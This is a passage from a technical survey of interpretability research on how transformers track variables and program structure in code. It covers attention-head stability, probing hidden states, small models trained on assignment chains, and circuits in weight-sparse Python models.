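In a model with eight layers, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Other designs showed a similar dip, which was deeper in models with more layers. Heads in the middle layers also differed most from the other heads in their layer. Luger and colleagues found attention patterns hardest to read in the middle layers, so the heads that most need careful description may also be the least likely to reappear.

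Attention sinks could inflate these scores. If two heads both give 0.8 of their attention to the first token and the remaining 0.2 to different tokens, the cosine for that row is 0.94, even though they share only the sink. Choosing the best match in each layer raises the scores further. A stability of 0.70 is therefore less reassuring than it may seem.

Stability fell sharply as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Many functions are longer than 50 tokens, so the study doesn't show how often heads for long-range dependencies recur. Training with the optimizer AdamW, which keeps a model's weights from growing too large, made heads more stable in the deeper models and barely changed how well those models predicted text.

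Bali and colleagues also compared the residual streams of different runs and found them more alike than the heads that write to them. They measured similarity differently for the streams and the heads, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the result suggests that two models can hold much the same information about a token even when different heads wrote it.

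## Reading program structure from hidden states

When a head copies the value of `x` to a later line, the value stays in the residual stream there, so higher layers don't need to attend to the definition again. If this happens in layer 6, the attention maps from layer 7 onwards may not show that the later line depends on the definition.

A relation can also run through a third token, so that no head attends directly from the use to the definition. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) point out in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that information from different tokens mixes more with every layer, which makes raw attention weights unreliable as explanations. For example, Luger and colleagues saw a head attend from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a".

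Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states directly. A hidden state is the residual-stream vector at one token after a given layer. Models seem to store different kinds of information in different parts of this vector. For example, a small model trained on assignments stores names and values in separate parts. *Talking Heads* found a three-dimensional subspace of GPT-2's hidden states that encodes the positions of items in a list. The model had trouble copying the right item when many items crowded into that subspace.

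### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the hidden state at the last `x` of a program contains the value of `x`.

1. Run the model on many programs in which `x` has different values, and save the hidden state at the last `x` after one layer.
2. Label each hidden state with the correct value.
3. Fit a classifier to most of these examples, usually `softmax(Wh + b)`. Here *h* is the hidden state, and training adjusts only *W* and *b*. The model itself stays fixed.
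4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the remaining programs, then repeat the procedure for the other layers.

A probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself instead of reading an answer that the model has worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In a control task, every word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so the probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the model. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

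*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks differ too much from the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise the label. The objection also applies to code, where the value of `x` depends on the program, not the name.

The second problem is that probes may rely on surface cues in the text. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) trained probes to read the current state of several locks from the hidden states of Qwen3-8B. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples, was 0.79. A simple classifier that saw only the text scored 0.77, so the probes may have picked up little more than word statistics. The probes scored 0.92 to 0.96 just after a value was written but only 0.55 to 0.70 five turns later, where guessing would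 score 0.5. Shuffling the labels, as *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) does, would not reveal a reliance on surface cues, because it also breaks the link between the labels and those cues.

Even a probe that passes these checks shows only what information is present, not which head put it there.

### Syntax trees and data flow

Early probes of code models looked for syntax. Wan and colleagues, whose comparison of attention maps with syntax trees came from the same study, trained a matrix *B* so that

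`‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²`

matched the number of steps between tokens *i* and *j* in the syntax tree. The rank correlation between predicted and true distances was 0.60 for CodeBERT's input vectors, before any attention, and 0.85 after layer 5. The first figure shows how much the probe can get from the input alone. The programs used for training had at most 100 tokens, so the result says little about long distances.

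*AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) recovered the whole syntax tree, including its node labels. The probe projects each hidden state into a smaller space and predicts how high in the tree each pair of neighbouring tokens joins. In the program `x = 7` followed by `if x: print(x)`, the `7` and the `if` join only at the root, so the first split falls between them. Repeatedly splitting each part in the same way, as Wan and colleagues did with attention maps, gives the full structure.

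On Python, the rebuilt trees had an F-score of about 0.75 for both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. A version of CodeBERT with random weights in its layers scored 0.37, so the probe was not simply parsing the code by itself. But RoBERTa, trained only on English text, reached 0.68, so much of the structure the probe recovers doesn't depend on training on code. Scores peaked in the middle layers, and the best results came from a space of 64 to 128 dimensions out of 768.

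Anand and colleagues grouped pairs of hidden states into clusters and checked whether new pairs fell into a cluster with the right label, which avoided training a classifier. There were usually more clusters than labels. Anand and colleagues took this as evidence that the models encode the labelled relations non-linearly and that simple probes are therefore inadequate. However, the AST-Probe results suggest that a linear projection can still recover a good deal of program structure.

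The data-flow results come closest to variable tracking. In GraphCodeBERT's last layer, the method correctly labelled 93% to 94% of linked pairs of identifiers but only 71% of unlinked ones. In the other models, it correctly labelled 57% to 69% of unlinked pairs. Data-flow edges often join two occurrences of the same name, so the clusters may partly reflect matching names.

Results were weaker for the tree distance between a keyword and an identifier. Anand and colleagues interpret this as a failure to distinguish common syntactic structures. For GraphCodeBERT, accuracy fell from 79% at a distance of two steps to 49% at six. Random guessing among the five possible distances would give 20%, so the hidden states contain some information about tree distance, but not enough to identify the structure reliably.

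### Variable types in Python, Java and Go

*Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, 2025) connects probe results to particular attention heads in Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B, using generated programs. Its abstract mentions variable declarations and function scope, but the experiments cover only variable types, and the paper leaves scope to future work.

They first looked for heads that, at a variable's name, always gave the most attention to its type. Each model had heads that did so in all three languages. In Go, and in Python annotations such as `x: int`, the type comes after the name, so under the causal mask these heads must attend from a later mention of the variable. Finding the right type from there presumably requires an earlier head to mark which variable each type belongs to, as in the two-head lookup.

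Probes on the outputs of these heads identified the type perfectly. Probes on the residual stream were also perfect in the language they were trained on, and scored 72% to 100% in the other two. North and colleagues conclude that the models represent types independently of the programming language. However, `int` is spelled the same in all three languages, so a head that only copied the word would produce similar vectors, which could explain part of the transfer.

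They then set the output of the type-moving heads to zero and retested the same residual-stream probes. Before this ablation, every score in the table was 100%.

| Model | Python probe on Python | Java probe on Java | Go probe on Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-J 6B | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44% | 98% | 91% |

Accuracy fell to between 20% and 75%, depending on the language. The heads clearly affect the type information that the probes read, but much of it survives in Java, so these models must have another way to carry it. North and colleagues did not report removing random heads for comparison. Some of the drop may come from hidden states that no longer resemble those the probes were trained on. The experiment also measured only the probes' accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the models themselves could no longer track the types.

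### What a variable does in a program

A variable's type is often written next to its name, but its role depends on how its values change during the program. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested whether models represent eleven roles that Jorma Sajaniemi defined to study human programmers.

| Role | What the variable does | Agreement with human labels (F-score) |
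|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Keeps its first value | 0.70 |
| Stepper | Moves through a predictable series | 0.72 |
| Walker | Traverses a data structure | 0.88 |
| Follower | Takes its values from another changing variable | 0.86 |
| Gatherer | Accumulates individual values | 0.80 |
| Most-recent holder | Holds the latest value | 0.55 |
| Most-wanted holder | Holds the best value so far | 0.95 |
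| One-way flag | Changes at most once between two values | 0.89 |
| Container | Stores items that the program adds or removes | 0.77 |
| Organizer | Reorders its items | 0.87 |
| Temporary | Holds data briefly | 0.69 |

Steppers and gatherers can both be updated by addition, so recognising an addition is not enough to tell them apart. The stepper in `i += 1` has a predictable next value, while the next value of the gatherer in `total += price` depends on the data.

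The labels come from rules that check each variable's initialisation, updates and uses. Vasson and colleagues applied them to 126,926 files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, and found at least one role for about 1.7 million of 3.5 million variables. The last column of the table comes from a human check of 660 variables. The rules missed about a third of the roles the human annotator assigned, so some variables used as negative examples of a role probably do have it.

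The researchers trained linear probes on four layers each of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. Excluding Ruby, the test set had 4,238 pairs, each made up of a variable that had a role and a similar variable that lacked it. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.906 to 0.913, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

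Variable names explain little of this. When the researchers gave the target variables neutral names in 100 pairs per role, the AUROC fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, to between 0.878 and 0.887. On the same pairs, the AUROC of a classifier given only the code's text fell from 0.740 to 0.723, and that of one given only the variable's name fell from 0.602 to 0.492. However, the researchers left comments and the names of other variables unchanged, and these could still reveal the role.

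### Ranking an edit correctly and still misclassifying it

A harder test uses edits that change the code's behaviour but little of its text. For example, replacing `total += result` with `total = result` changes the role of `total` from gatherer to most-recent holder. On 1,698 such edits, which language models had reviewed, the probes scored the original above the edited version 81.3% to 87.7% of the time, while the text classifier did so 75.0% of the time.

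But the probes still classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having the role they had lost. If a probe labels any variable scoring above 0.5 a gatherer, and scores the original 0.9 and the edited version 0.7, it ranks the pair correctly but labels both as gatherers. The balanced accuracy of 0.610 to 0.637 implies that the probes classified more than 90% of the originals as having the role, so they usually gave both versions the same label.

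The gap suggests that the edit affects the score less than the surroundings do. After the edit, the variable is still called `total`, still starts at zero and still changes inside a loop. Gatherers often have these features, so a probe trained on ordinary code is likely to rely on them. When two versions of the same program are compared, the shared features cancel out and the ranking depends on the small effect of the update. The hidden states therefore contain some information about what the variable does, but a positive result for a single variable is weak evidence that it is a gatherer. A higher threshold would reject more edited variables, but also more genuine gatherers.

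The probe's position also matters. Vasson and colleagues fitted separate probes at three positions in one layer of each model and repeated the ranking test.

| Where the probe reads | Originals ranked above edits |
|---|---|
| At the variable's name in the statement | 49.5% to 59.4% |
| At the end of the statement | 79.0% to 91.5% |
| At a mention of the variable inserted after the statement | 85.6% to 92.0% |

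The scores in the first row are low because of the causal mask. At the first `total` in `total = total + price`, the model has not yet received the expression that determines the role. A study that probed only the names being assigned could wrongly conclude that the model misses the relation. The main results use the inserted mention, but the second row shows that most of the information is also available in unmodified code.

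### From reading a role to changing it

If a model uses its representation of a role when it writes code, changing that representation should change the code. Vasson and colleagues tested this in the three Gemma models, using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state down into a few active features. They steered the models either by adding the direction of a role-related feature to the hidden state while the model solved short programming problems, or by altering the model's weights so that it could no longer write that direction into the hidden state.

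Removing a direction often removed the role but seldom left a working program.

| Model | Cases tested | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 |

Changes succeeded only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points more often than with random features, and the confidence intervals included zero. Adding a direction did no better, with a difference of 0.9 to 1.9 points. In a separate comparison that limited the loss of correct programs, the best strength was zero in 10 of 11 combinations of model and role.

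One reason may be that the features track something broader than the role. A feature chosen for one-way flags, which its public description links to Boolean data types, had an AUROC of 0.949 on ordinary pairs but only 0.354 on the edits, where it tended to score the wrong version higher. The models were also weak at programming. Without steering, Gemma 3 4B solved only 14 of 121 problems, so a changed program was unlikely to pass. The results don't rule out that models use role information, but they give no good evidence that these directions control it.

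### Information that the model cannot use yet

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how long an answer is present before the model can use it. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B short Python programs with single-digit results and trained a probe for each layer. They also copied the hidden state from the end of the prompt into a second run whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

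On average, the probe first decoded the correct digit 10.7 layers before the model's own layers could produce it from the copied state, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. A probe can occasionally be right by chance, but the main findings held when the researchers required correct results at two or three consecutive layers. The copied-state test is strict because in a normal run the later layers can still attend to the code, so a state that fails the test may be incomplete but still useful.

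As function calls went from one to three levels deep, the share of programs in which the answer became usable and survived to the output fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, but the layer where the probe first succeeded hardly changed. When the answer never became usable, copying the early hidden state into the last few layers recovered the correct digit 22% to 38% of the time, depending on the task.

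## Small models trained to follow variable assignments

In a small model that performs only one task, researchers can more easily find which heads put a variable's value into a hidden state, because they design every program and can examine the model at any stage of training. Wu and colleagues, who compared the residual stream to addressable memory, trained such a model from random weights to look up variables.

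### The task

Each program has 16 lines that assign a digit or another variable to a variable, followed by a line that asks for one variable's value. This is a shortened example:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
m = k
z = q
#z:
```

The correct next token is `8`, three hops away from `z`. The lines for `k` and `m` form a distractor chain that doesn't affect the answer. Other distractors branch off the relevant chain, as `p = q` would here. Because each character is one token and a full program has only 67 tokens, the difficulty lies in following the right chain rather than in the distance.

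In early versions of the task, models learned shortcuts, such as picking the number at the root of the longest chain, instead of following the variables. Wu and colleagues therefore made sure most programs had several long chains. When a new line referred to an earlier variable, the chance of extending a particular chain was proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three assignments was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. The final dataset had equal numbers of programs with one, two, three and four hops, 450,000 of them for training and 49,000 for testing.

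The model has 12 layers with 8 heads each, 37.8 million parameters and rotary position embedding.

### Three phases of training

During the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit. It was right about 12% of the time, little better than guessing.

Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed near that level until about step 14,000. In this phase, the model favoured the number on line 1 and, to a lesser extent, the number on line 2. Line 1 always assigns a number because there is no earlier variable to refer to, and long chains often start there. The model was right for more than 90% of the programs with the answer on line 1 and about 65% of those with the answer on line 2. Most of the 56% accuracy came from favouring these positions, though it could easily be mistaken for a partial ability to follow variables.

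In the third phase, accuracy rose to 99% and eventually exceeded 99.9%, regardless of the number of hops or which line held the answer. Five more runs starting from different random weights went through the same three phases. The model also did about as well when the researchers withheld a tenth of all variable-number combinations from training, so it had not simply memorised assignments such as `b = 8`.

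*Syntax vs. Semantics* offers an explanation for such plateaus. The training signal that reaches a token's attention score is proportional to the token's attention weight, so a head that already concentrates on easy, frequent tokens receives almost no signal about the token it should attend to instead. Other things being equal, a token with a weight of 0.001 produces a hundredth as much signal as one with a weight of 0.1. In a small transformer trained on synthetic code, the model learned variable references sooner when the training signal from tokens such as `=` and `;` was blocked, or when these tokens were removed from the programs. But both changes also leave the model with less to learn, which could explain part of the speed-up. In the task with 17-line programs, the main competitor for attention was probably the number on line 1, not punctuation.

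### Following a number through the model

To find out how the trained model gets its answer, Wu and colleagues used activation patching. They changed the number at the root of the chain, for example from `b = 8` to `b = 5`, and copied one vector at a time from the changed run into the original run. If the answer changes from 8 to 5, the vector must carry information about that digit, since nothing else differs between the two programs. They first replaced whole residual-stream vectors, then the outputs of single heads. Because the chain's location varies from program to program, they selected tokens by their role in the chain rather than their position.

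The number moved along the chain from one assignment to the next. In the table, "head 6.5" means head 5 in layer 6, counting from zero.

| Step | Movement of the number | Main heads |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | From `8` in `b = 8` to `b` in `q = b` | 6.5 and, less strongly, 7.7 |
| Second hop | From there to `q` in `z = q` | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4, shared with the third hop |
| Third hop | From there to `z` in `#z:` | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4, shared with the second hop |
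| Delivery | From `z` to the final colon | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

The model therefore works forwards through the chain rather than backwards from `z`. At each assignment, it fetches the value from the line that the assignment refers to. The causal mask means that it does this before it has any information about which variable the last line queries. Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third hops, which suggests that the model has learned a reusable lookup rather than a separate rule for each position in the chain.

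This account works less well for longer chains. In four-hop programs, the signal disappeared after the second assignment, although the model still answered almost all of them correctly. One possible reason is that the number reaches the answer by several routes, so replacing one vector leaves another copy intact. The number could also skip some of the lines.

The model also stayed highly accurate on chains of up to 13 hops when the answer was not in the first lines. At one hop per layer, a 12-layer model doesn't have enough layers to follow 13 hops. It might shorten chains, as in the doubling method, by storing that `z` depends on `b` before it has computed the value of `b`. Patching only the root number would not reveal such a step. The programs with long chains may also have been easier than they seem. If they still had 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain left only three other lines, so there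 were few wrong numbers to choose from.

Newer work shows another way to cover more hops than there are layers. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, trained small looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, on chains of assignments. As the computation moved along a chain, the heads attended to lines further and further up the chain, so a single layer could advance by several lines. In 108 of 165 layer steps, the advance exactly matched the distance attention covered. This differs from strict doubling because the heads attend to several overlapping lines rather than making jumps that double in length.

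### Names and numbers in separate subspaces

If the model uses the two-head lookup, the vector at the `8` should hold both `b` and 8. Wu and colleagues tested this on the vectors that enter layer 6 at the right-hand side of each assignment in the chain. They reduced each vector to 256 components and trained one classifier to predict the number and another to predict the name on the left of the equals sign. A penalty forced the classifiers to rely on few components, and they used 10 for the number and 26 for the name.

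They then swapped only these components between programs, which had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases for numbers and 87.08% for names. This is better evidence than the classifiers' accuracy because it shows that the model uses the information in these components. The result also fits the two-head lookup well, although the head experiments traced only the number and don't show which heads write the names.

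A probe for the current values of all 26 possible variables, applied at the end of each line, did poorly. In the best layer, it found the right value for only 30.87% of the assigned variables and got the whole state right 8.90% of the time. One explanation is that the values remain spread across the assignments and no single vector contains them all. This is likelier than Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the model tracks only the relevant variables, because the relevant variable isn't identified until the last line.

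### The shortcut that survives training

The final model still uses the number on line 1 as a shortcut. In most programs with the answer on that line, an early head copies the number to the final colon without following the chain. Replacing the colon's vector at layer 2 changed the answer in more than 80% of these programs throughout the rest of training. The replacement should have had less effect if the slower mechanism had also delivered the original number. The model seems to use both routes in one-hop programs. The shortcut for line 2, by contrast, faded as the general mechanism developed.

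Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism builds on the shortcut and overrides it when necessary. The ordinary test set could not reveal the shortcut's weakness because all its programs had the same length. When the researchers varied the length from 2 to 25 lines, the model remained accurate if the answer was on line 2 or later, but if it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A model with over 99.9% accuracy can thus contain the general mechanism and still not use it on some programs that the mechanism could solve.

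### Variable lookup combined with addition

A still smaller model lets researchers inspect both steps of the lookup directly in the weights. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a transformer with two layers and one head per layer to look up variables and add them. For example, after `b = 17`, it should answer `b + 19` with 36. Sums wrap around at 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11.

In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it and receives that variable's name, while the final equals sign receives the names of the variables in the sum. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers that carry those names. The two-head lookup and the circuit that Gao and colleagues found for `current` have the same arrangement. The feed-forward layer then adds the two numbers. The researchers ran this last part of the network alone on every possible pair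 of numbers, and it was right for 99.94% of them.

The model learned addition first. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, it learned to look up most variables, but it still failed when `b` was the second term in a sum, an arrangement absent from the training data. This failure disappeared between steps 14,500 and 16,000, when the first-layer head began to attend to `b` as strongly as to other variables. The final model was right 99.6% of the time on new arrangements of variables and 99.4% of the time on pairs of numbers withheld from training.

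### LEGO and the effect of repeated layers

*Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier task in which each variable is 1 or −1 and each step keeps or flips the sign. In `d=-c; b=-a; c=+b; a=+1`, the values of `a`, `b`, `c` and `d` are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The clauses appear in random order, so a variable can be used before it is defined. A real program could not run in that order, but the models can attend to later clauses because they have no causal mask.

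The researchers compared BERT with ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. Both learned to solve chains of 12 variables. When the training answers covered only the first six variables in each chain, BERT did slightly better than chance on the seventh. ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth and still better than chance on the ninth. Because its layers share weights, ALBERT can learn to follow one assignment and repeat that step in the next layer, whereas BERT has to learn the step separately in each layer.

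BERT did much better on LEGO if it had first trained on ordinary text. Some of its heads already attended from each token to other copies of the same token, like the duplicate-token heads in surveys. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern "association", and in LEGO it connects a variable's definition to its use. Other heads attended to nearby tokens, which helps carry out the operation within a clause. To test whether these patterns caused the improvement, the researchers trained the heads of a BERT with random weights to produce both patterns on random data. This model then generalised far better on LEGO than a BERT without this preparation, even though it had never seen real text.

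Here, too, the models learned a shortcut first. The last variable in a chain is the only one that occurs just once, and its value depends only on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even. Models with random initial weights learned to predict this variable before almost all the others, probably by counting the signs. Training models on the first five variables and the last one encouraged this shortcut, and accuracy on the variables in between dropped considerably. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) uses LEGO to study how such shortcuts affect models that learn a series of related tasks.

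### Reassignment, scope and loops

These tasks leave out much of what makes variables in real programs difficult. In LEGO, every variable gets exactly one value, and the sample program in Wu and colleagues' paper also assigns each variable only once. None of the tasks has functions or loops. A head can therefore succeed by finding any value assigned to the right name, whereas in real code that value might be out of date.

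Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *When Context Changes* with a one-layer transformer that copies each value with a probability equal to its attention weight. Suppose the current assignment has a score one point higher than each of four old ones. By the formula for competing tokens, its weight is 0.40, and the old assignments together get 0.60. A model that always chose the most likely token would still be right if the old values were all different. But if three of the old assignments had set the variable to the same number, that number would have a probability of 0.45, and the model would choose it instead of the current value.

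The same kind of mistake occurs in much larger models. Guo and colleagues repeatedly reassigned a variable among unrelated lines and asked Qwen2.5-7B for the variable's latest value. Of 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the correct variable. The model was nearly perfect on equally long prompts without reassignments, so it could find the variable but often used the wrong assignment.

Recent work on scope and loops mostly trains models to write out the intermediate steps. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a model that handles a procedure call by writing a stack frame (a list of the procedure's local variables and their values) into its context. Later lookups can attend to that frame, so handling scope becomes partly a matter of finding the right text. *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation* (2025)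 trains models with about 154 million parameters to write the execution steps of programs with branches and `while` loops. The training programs have up to 40 lines and 103 steps, and the tests separately vary program length, number of steps and number of variables. Such experiments show whether a model can reliably repeat simple operations, but not whether attention could follow the same loop in a single pass. No published study seems to have traced a number through reassignments, scopes and loops as Wu and colleagues did for simple chains.

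### From artificial programs to ordinary code

Training on 17-line programs can produce attention heads that follow chains of variables, and patching located these heads in one model. Wu and colleagues compared their other training runs only by accuracy, so different heads may follow the chains in those models. A model trained on ordinary code may not learn this method at all, since few programs require it to follow a long chain without other clues.

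The small docstring model is a useful intermediate case. It has four attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and it learned from a mixture of English text and Python. A docstring is a description inside a function, and it often lists the function's arguments in order:

```python
def open_all(load, size, files, last):
    """
    :param load: first item
    :param size: total width
    :param
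```

The next word should be `files`. The model was right about 75% of the time on such examples. It could partly rely on counting lines, so the researchers added arguments to the definition but left them out of the docstring. Accuracy fell to 56%, still above the 17% for guessing.

Patching revealed a circuit with three parts.

1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies `size` to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from there to `files`. The vector at `files` then also holds the name of the preceding argument.
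2. In the docstring, head 1.4 acts as an induction head. From the last `param`, it attends to the word after the previous `param` and brings back `size`.
3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 match `size` at the last `param` with the `size` stored at `files`, and copy `files` as the answer.

The third part works like a variable lookup, with the preceding argument serving as the address. With only eight heads active, the model reached 42%, and adding three more raised this to 58%, slightly above the full model. The circuit therefore accounts for most of the behaviour on this task, although it finds names rather than values.

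Large pretrained models seem to handle chains differently from the model trained on 17-line programs. Jin and colleagues tested 13 of them on programs with three chains, each starting with a noun such as "apple" instead of a number, and found that they reliably followed only 1.4 to 3.6 assignments. In Qwen3-8B, the noun stayed at its original position until about layer 32 of 36, when the model copied it directly to the query. Before that, the model passed only the chain's identity from one assignment to the next, and only for a few lines. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) similarly found that language models gather the relevant information at the final question instead of updating states step by step.

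Jin and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on chains of 24 assignments from 15.5% to 99% by training 65,537 added parameters at the input of layer 14 while leaving the model's own weights fixed. The added parameters process each token separately, so the model's existing heads must still move information between lines. The same procedure worked better on later training checkpoints of another model, OLMo. With it, OLMo could reliably follow chains of up to 10.2 assignments after 84 billion training tokens and 23.7 after 336 billion, while the unmodified model stayed below two. Ordinary training had thus made the heads increasingly able to follow long chains, even though the model did not use this ability by default.

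## Circuits in sparse models trained on Python

Unlike the model that Wu and colleagues trained on 17-line programs, a model trained on general code uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, which makes any one task hard to isolate. To avoid this problem, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers to predict general Python code while holding nearly all the weights at zero, so that each part of the network connects to only a few others. ("Weight" here means a learned number in the model's matrices, not an attention weight.) The lookup that determines whether `current` is a set or a string comes from one of these models.

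### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer with vectors of 2,048 numbers, every feed-forward neuron takes all 2,048 as input. The model can therefore spread a property such as "inside a string" over hundreds of connections that also serve other purposes. A sparse model can do this much less because each neuron takes only a few numbers as input.

The training procedure imposes the limit gradually.

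1. The model starts out dense, and the optimizer AdamW updates all its weights.
2. After each update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero.
3. The share of weights it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, it ends at about 1 in 1,000.

A weight at zero still receives updates, so a connection can return if an update is large enough.

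Sparse autoencoders, which researchers apply to models after training, make the active features sparse but not necessarily the connections between them. Constraining the weights is a simple way to guarantee sparse connections, according to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but training then takes a great deal of compute.

Most of the models have eight layers and accept at most 256 tokens, so even the longest dependencies they can track are short by the standards of real files. The training data was 35 billion tokens of Python written by GPT-4 models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code. The resulting circuits may be tidier than those a model would learn from human-written code.

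### Pruning a model down to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, the choice between `in` and a colon depends on whether a loop began with `for` or `while`. In another, the model has to close a list with either one bracket or two.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into very small nodes. A node can be a neuron, one number in a query, key or value, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. Each node has a switch, and a separate round of training sets the switches to minimize

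`task loss + λ · number of nodes left on`

where λ is the price of keeping a node. The model's own weights stay fixed. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data, a method called mean ablation. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The result depends on the settings of the search, so the researchers made 256 pruning attempts for each combination of model and task.

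The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Gao and colleagues measure size mainly in edges, which favours sparse models by definition. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense circuit has 100 edges, because practically none of its weights are exactly zero, while a sparse circuit with the same nodes may have only ten or twenty. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) instead counted nodes in models trained on English stories. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of the three tasks, but only two did on the third, and by a smaller margin.

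The circuits were also necessary. When the researchers ablated only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task dropped severely.

They then interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a working day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these are best cases. The last column of the table gives the number of edges connecting each circuit's main parts to the rest of the model. A low number makes it more likely that someone could find the circuit by reading the weights without a task in mind.

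| Circuit | Main parts | Edges attached to these parts |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 1 query–key pair, 1 value entry | 41, including the 9 in the circuit |
| Closing a nested list | 6 channels (single entries of vectors) | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description |
| Finding a variable's type | 4 query–key pairs, 3 value entries | 100 |

Gao and colleagues are optimistic about doing this only for the first circuit.

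### Closing a string

A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The models' tokenizer combines an opening bracket and quotation mark into a single token, `("`, as in `print("`. The circuit that matches the closing mark to the opening one has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to `("` and another to `('`. Together, they write two numbers into the residual stream at that token. The first is a quote detector, which is positive for both tokens. The second gives the quote type, and is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
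2. In layer 10, a head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query is practically the same at every token, so later tokens attend to the opening quote and receive its type.
3. A positive result makes `")` more likely, and a negative one makes `')` more likely.

This is an unusually clear example of keys and values having separate roles. The match between query and key does not depend on the string's length.

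The nine edges don't explain how the model registers that a string has ended. After `print("a")`, the key of the first `("` would still match the query, so if the next line began with `print('`, the head would blend the two quote types. Yet across the training data, the number this head writes is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. The full model therefore probably uses other connections that the task didn't require. Gao and colleagues say they are confident in their account only for the kind of example in the task.

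### Counting brackets by averaging

The token after the last number in a list should be `]` if the list is flat and `]]` if it is nested. The model distinguishes the two cases in three steps.

1. Each `[` token produces a signal in one value entry of a head in layer 2.
2. The queries of this head are close to zero, so it attends about equally to every token so far. Its output is the average of the signal over the text.
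3. A head in layer 4 uses this average as its query and compares it with an attention sink. The sink here is an extra fixed score that belongs to no token. If the average is low, nearly all the attention goes to the sink. If it is high, the attention moves to the tokens and the head promotes `]]`.

The softmax makes the last step nearly all-or-nothing. When attention is split between one token and the sink, the token gets 0.7% of the weight if its score is 5 points below the sink's, and 99.3% if its score is 5 points above.

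The bracket-matching construction by Yao and colleagues also starts with an average, but it subtracts closing brackets and then removes the divisor to get the true depth. The Python circuit, as described, measures the share of tokens that are opening brackets without taking either of these steps, and that share indicates depth only in short programs.

The table shows the consequences, assuming a signal of 1 for each `[`, a threshold of 0.1, and one token for each name, symbol and number.

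| Program so far | `[` tokens | All tokens | Average | Circuit's choice | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x = [` and 5 numbers | 1 | 12 | 0.083 | `]` | `]` |
| `x = [[` and 5 numbers | 2 | 13 | 0.154 | `]]` | `]]` |
| `x = [[` and 20 numbers | 2 | 43 | 0.047 | `]` | `]]` |
| 6-token comment with a `[`, then `x = [` and 5 numbers | 2 | 18 | 0.111 | `]]` | `]` |

Gao and colleagues predicted the errors in the last two rows from the circuit, and the model made both. A comment that ended in an unmatched `[` led it to close a flat list with `]]`. In nested lists of up to about 70 elements, the probability of `]]` fell as the list grew, until `]` became more likely. The decline closely followed the shrinking average. The researchers call this context dilution and observed it in the full model as well as the pruned circuit.

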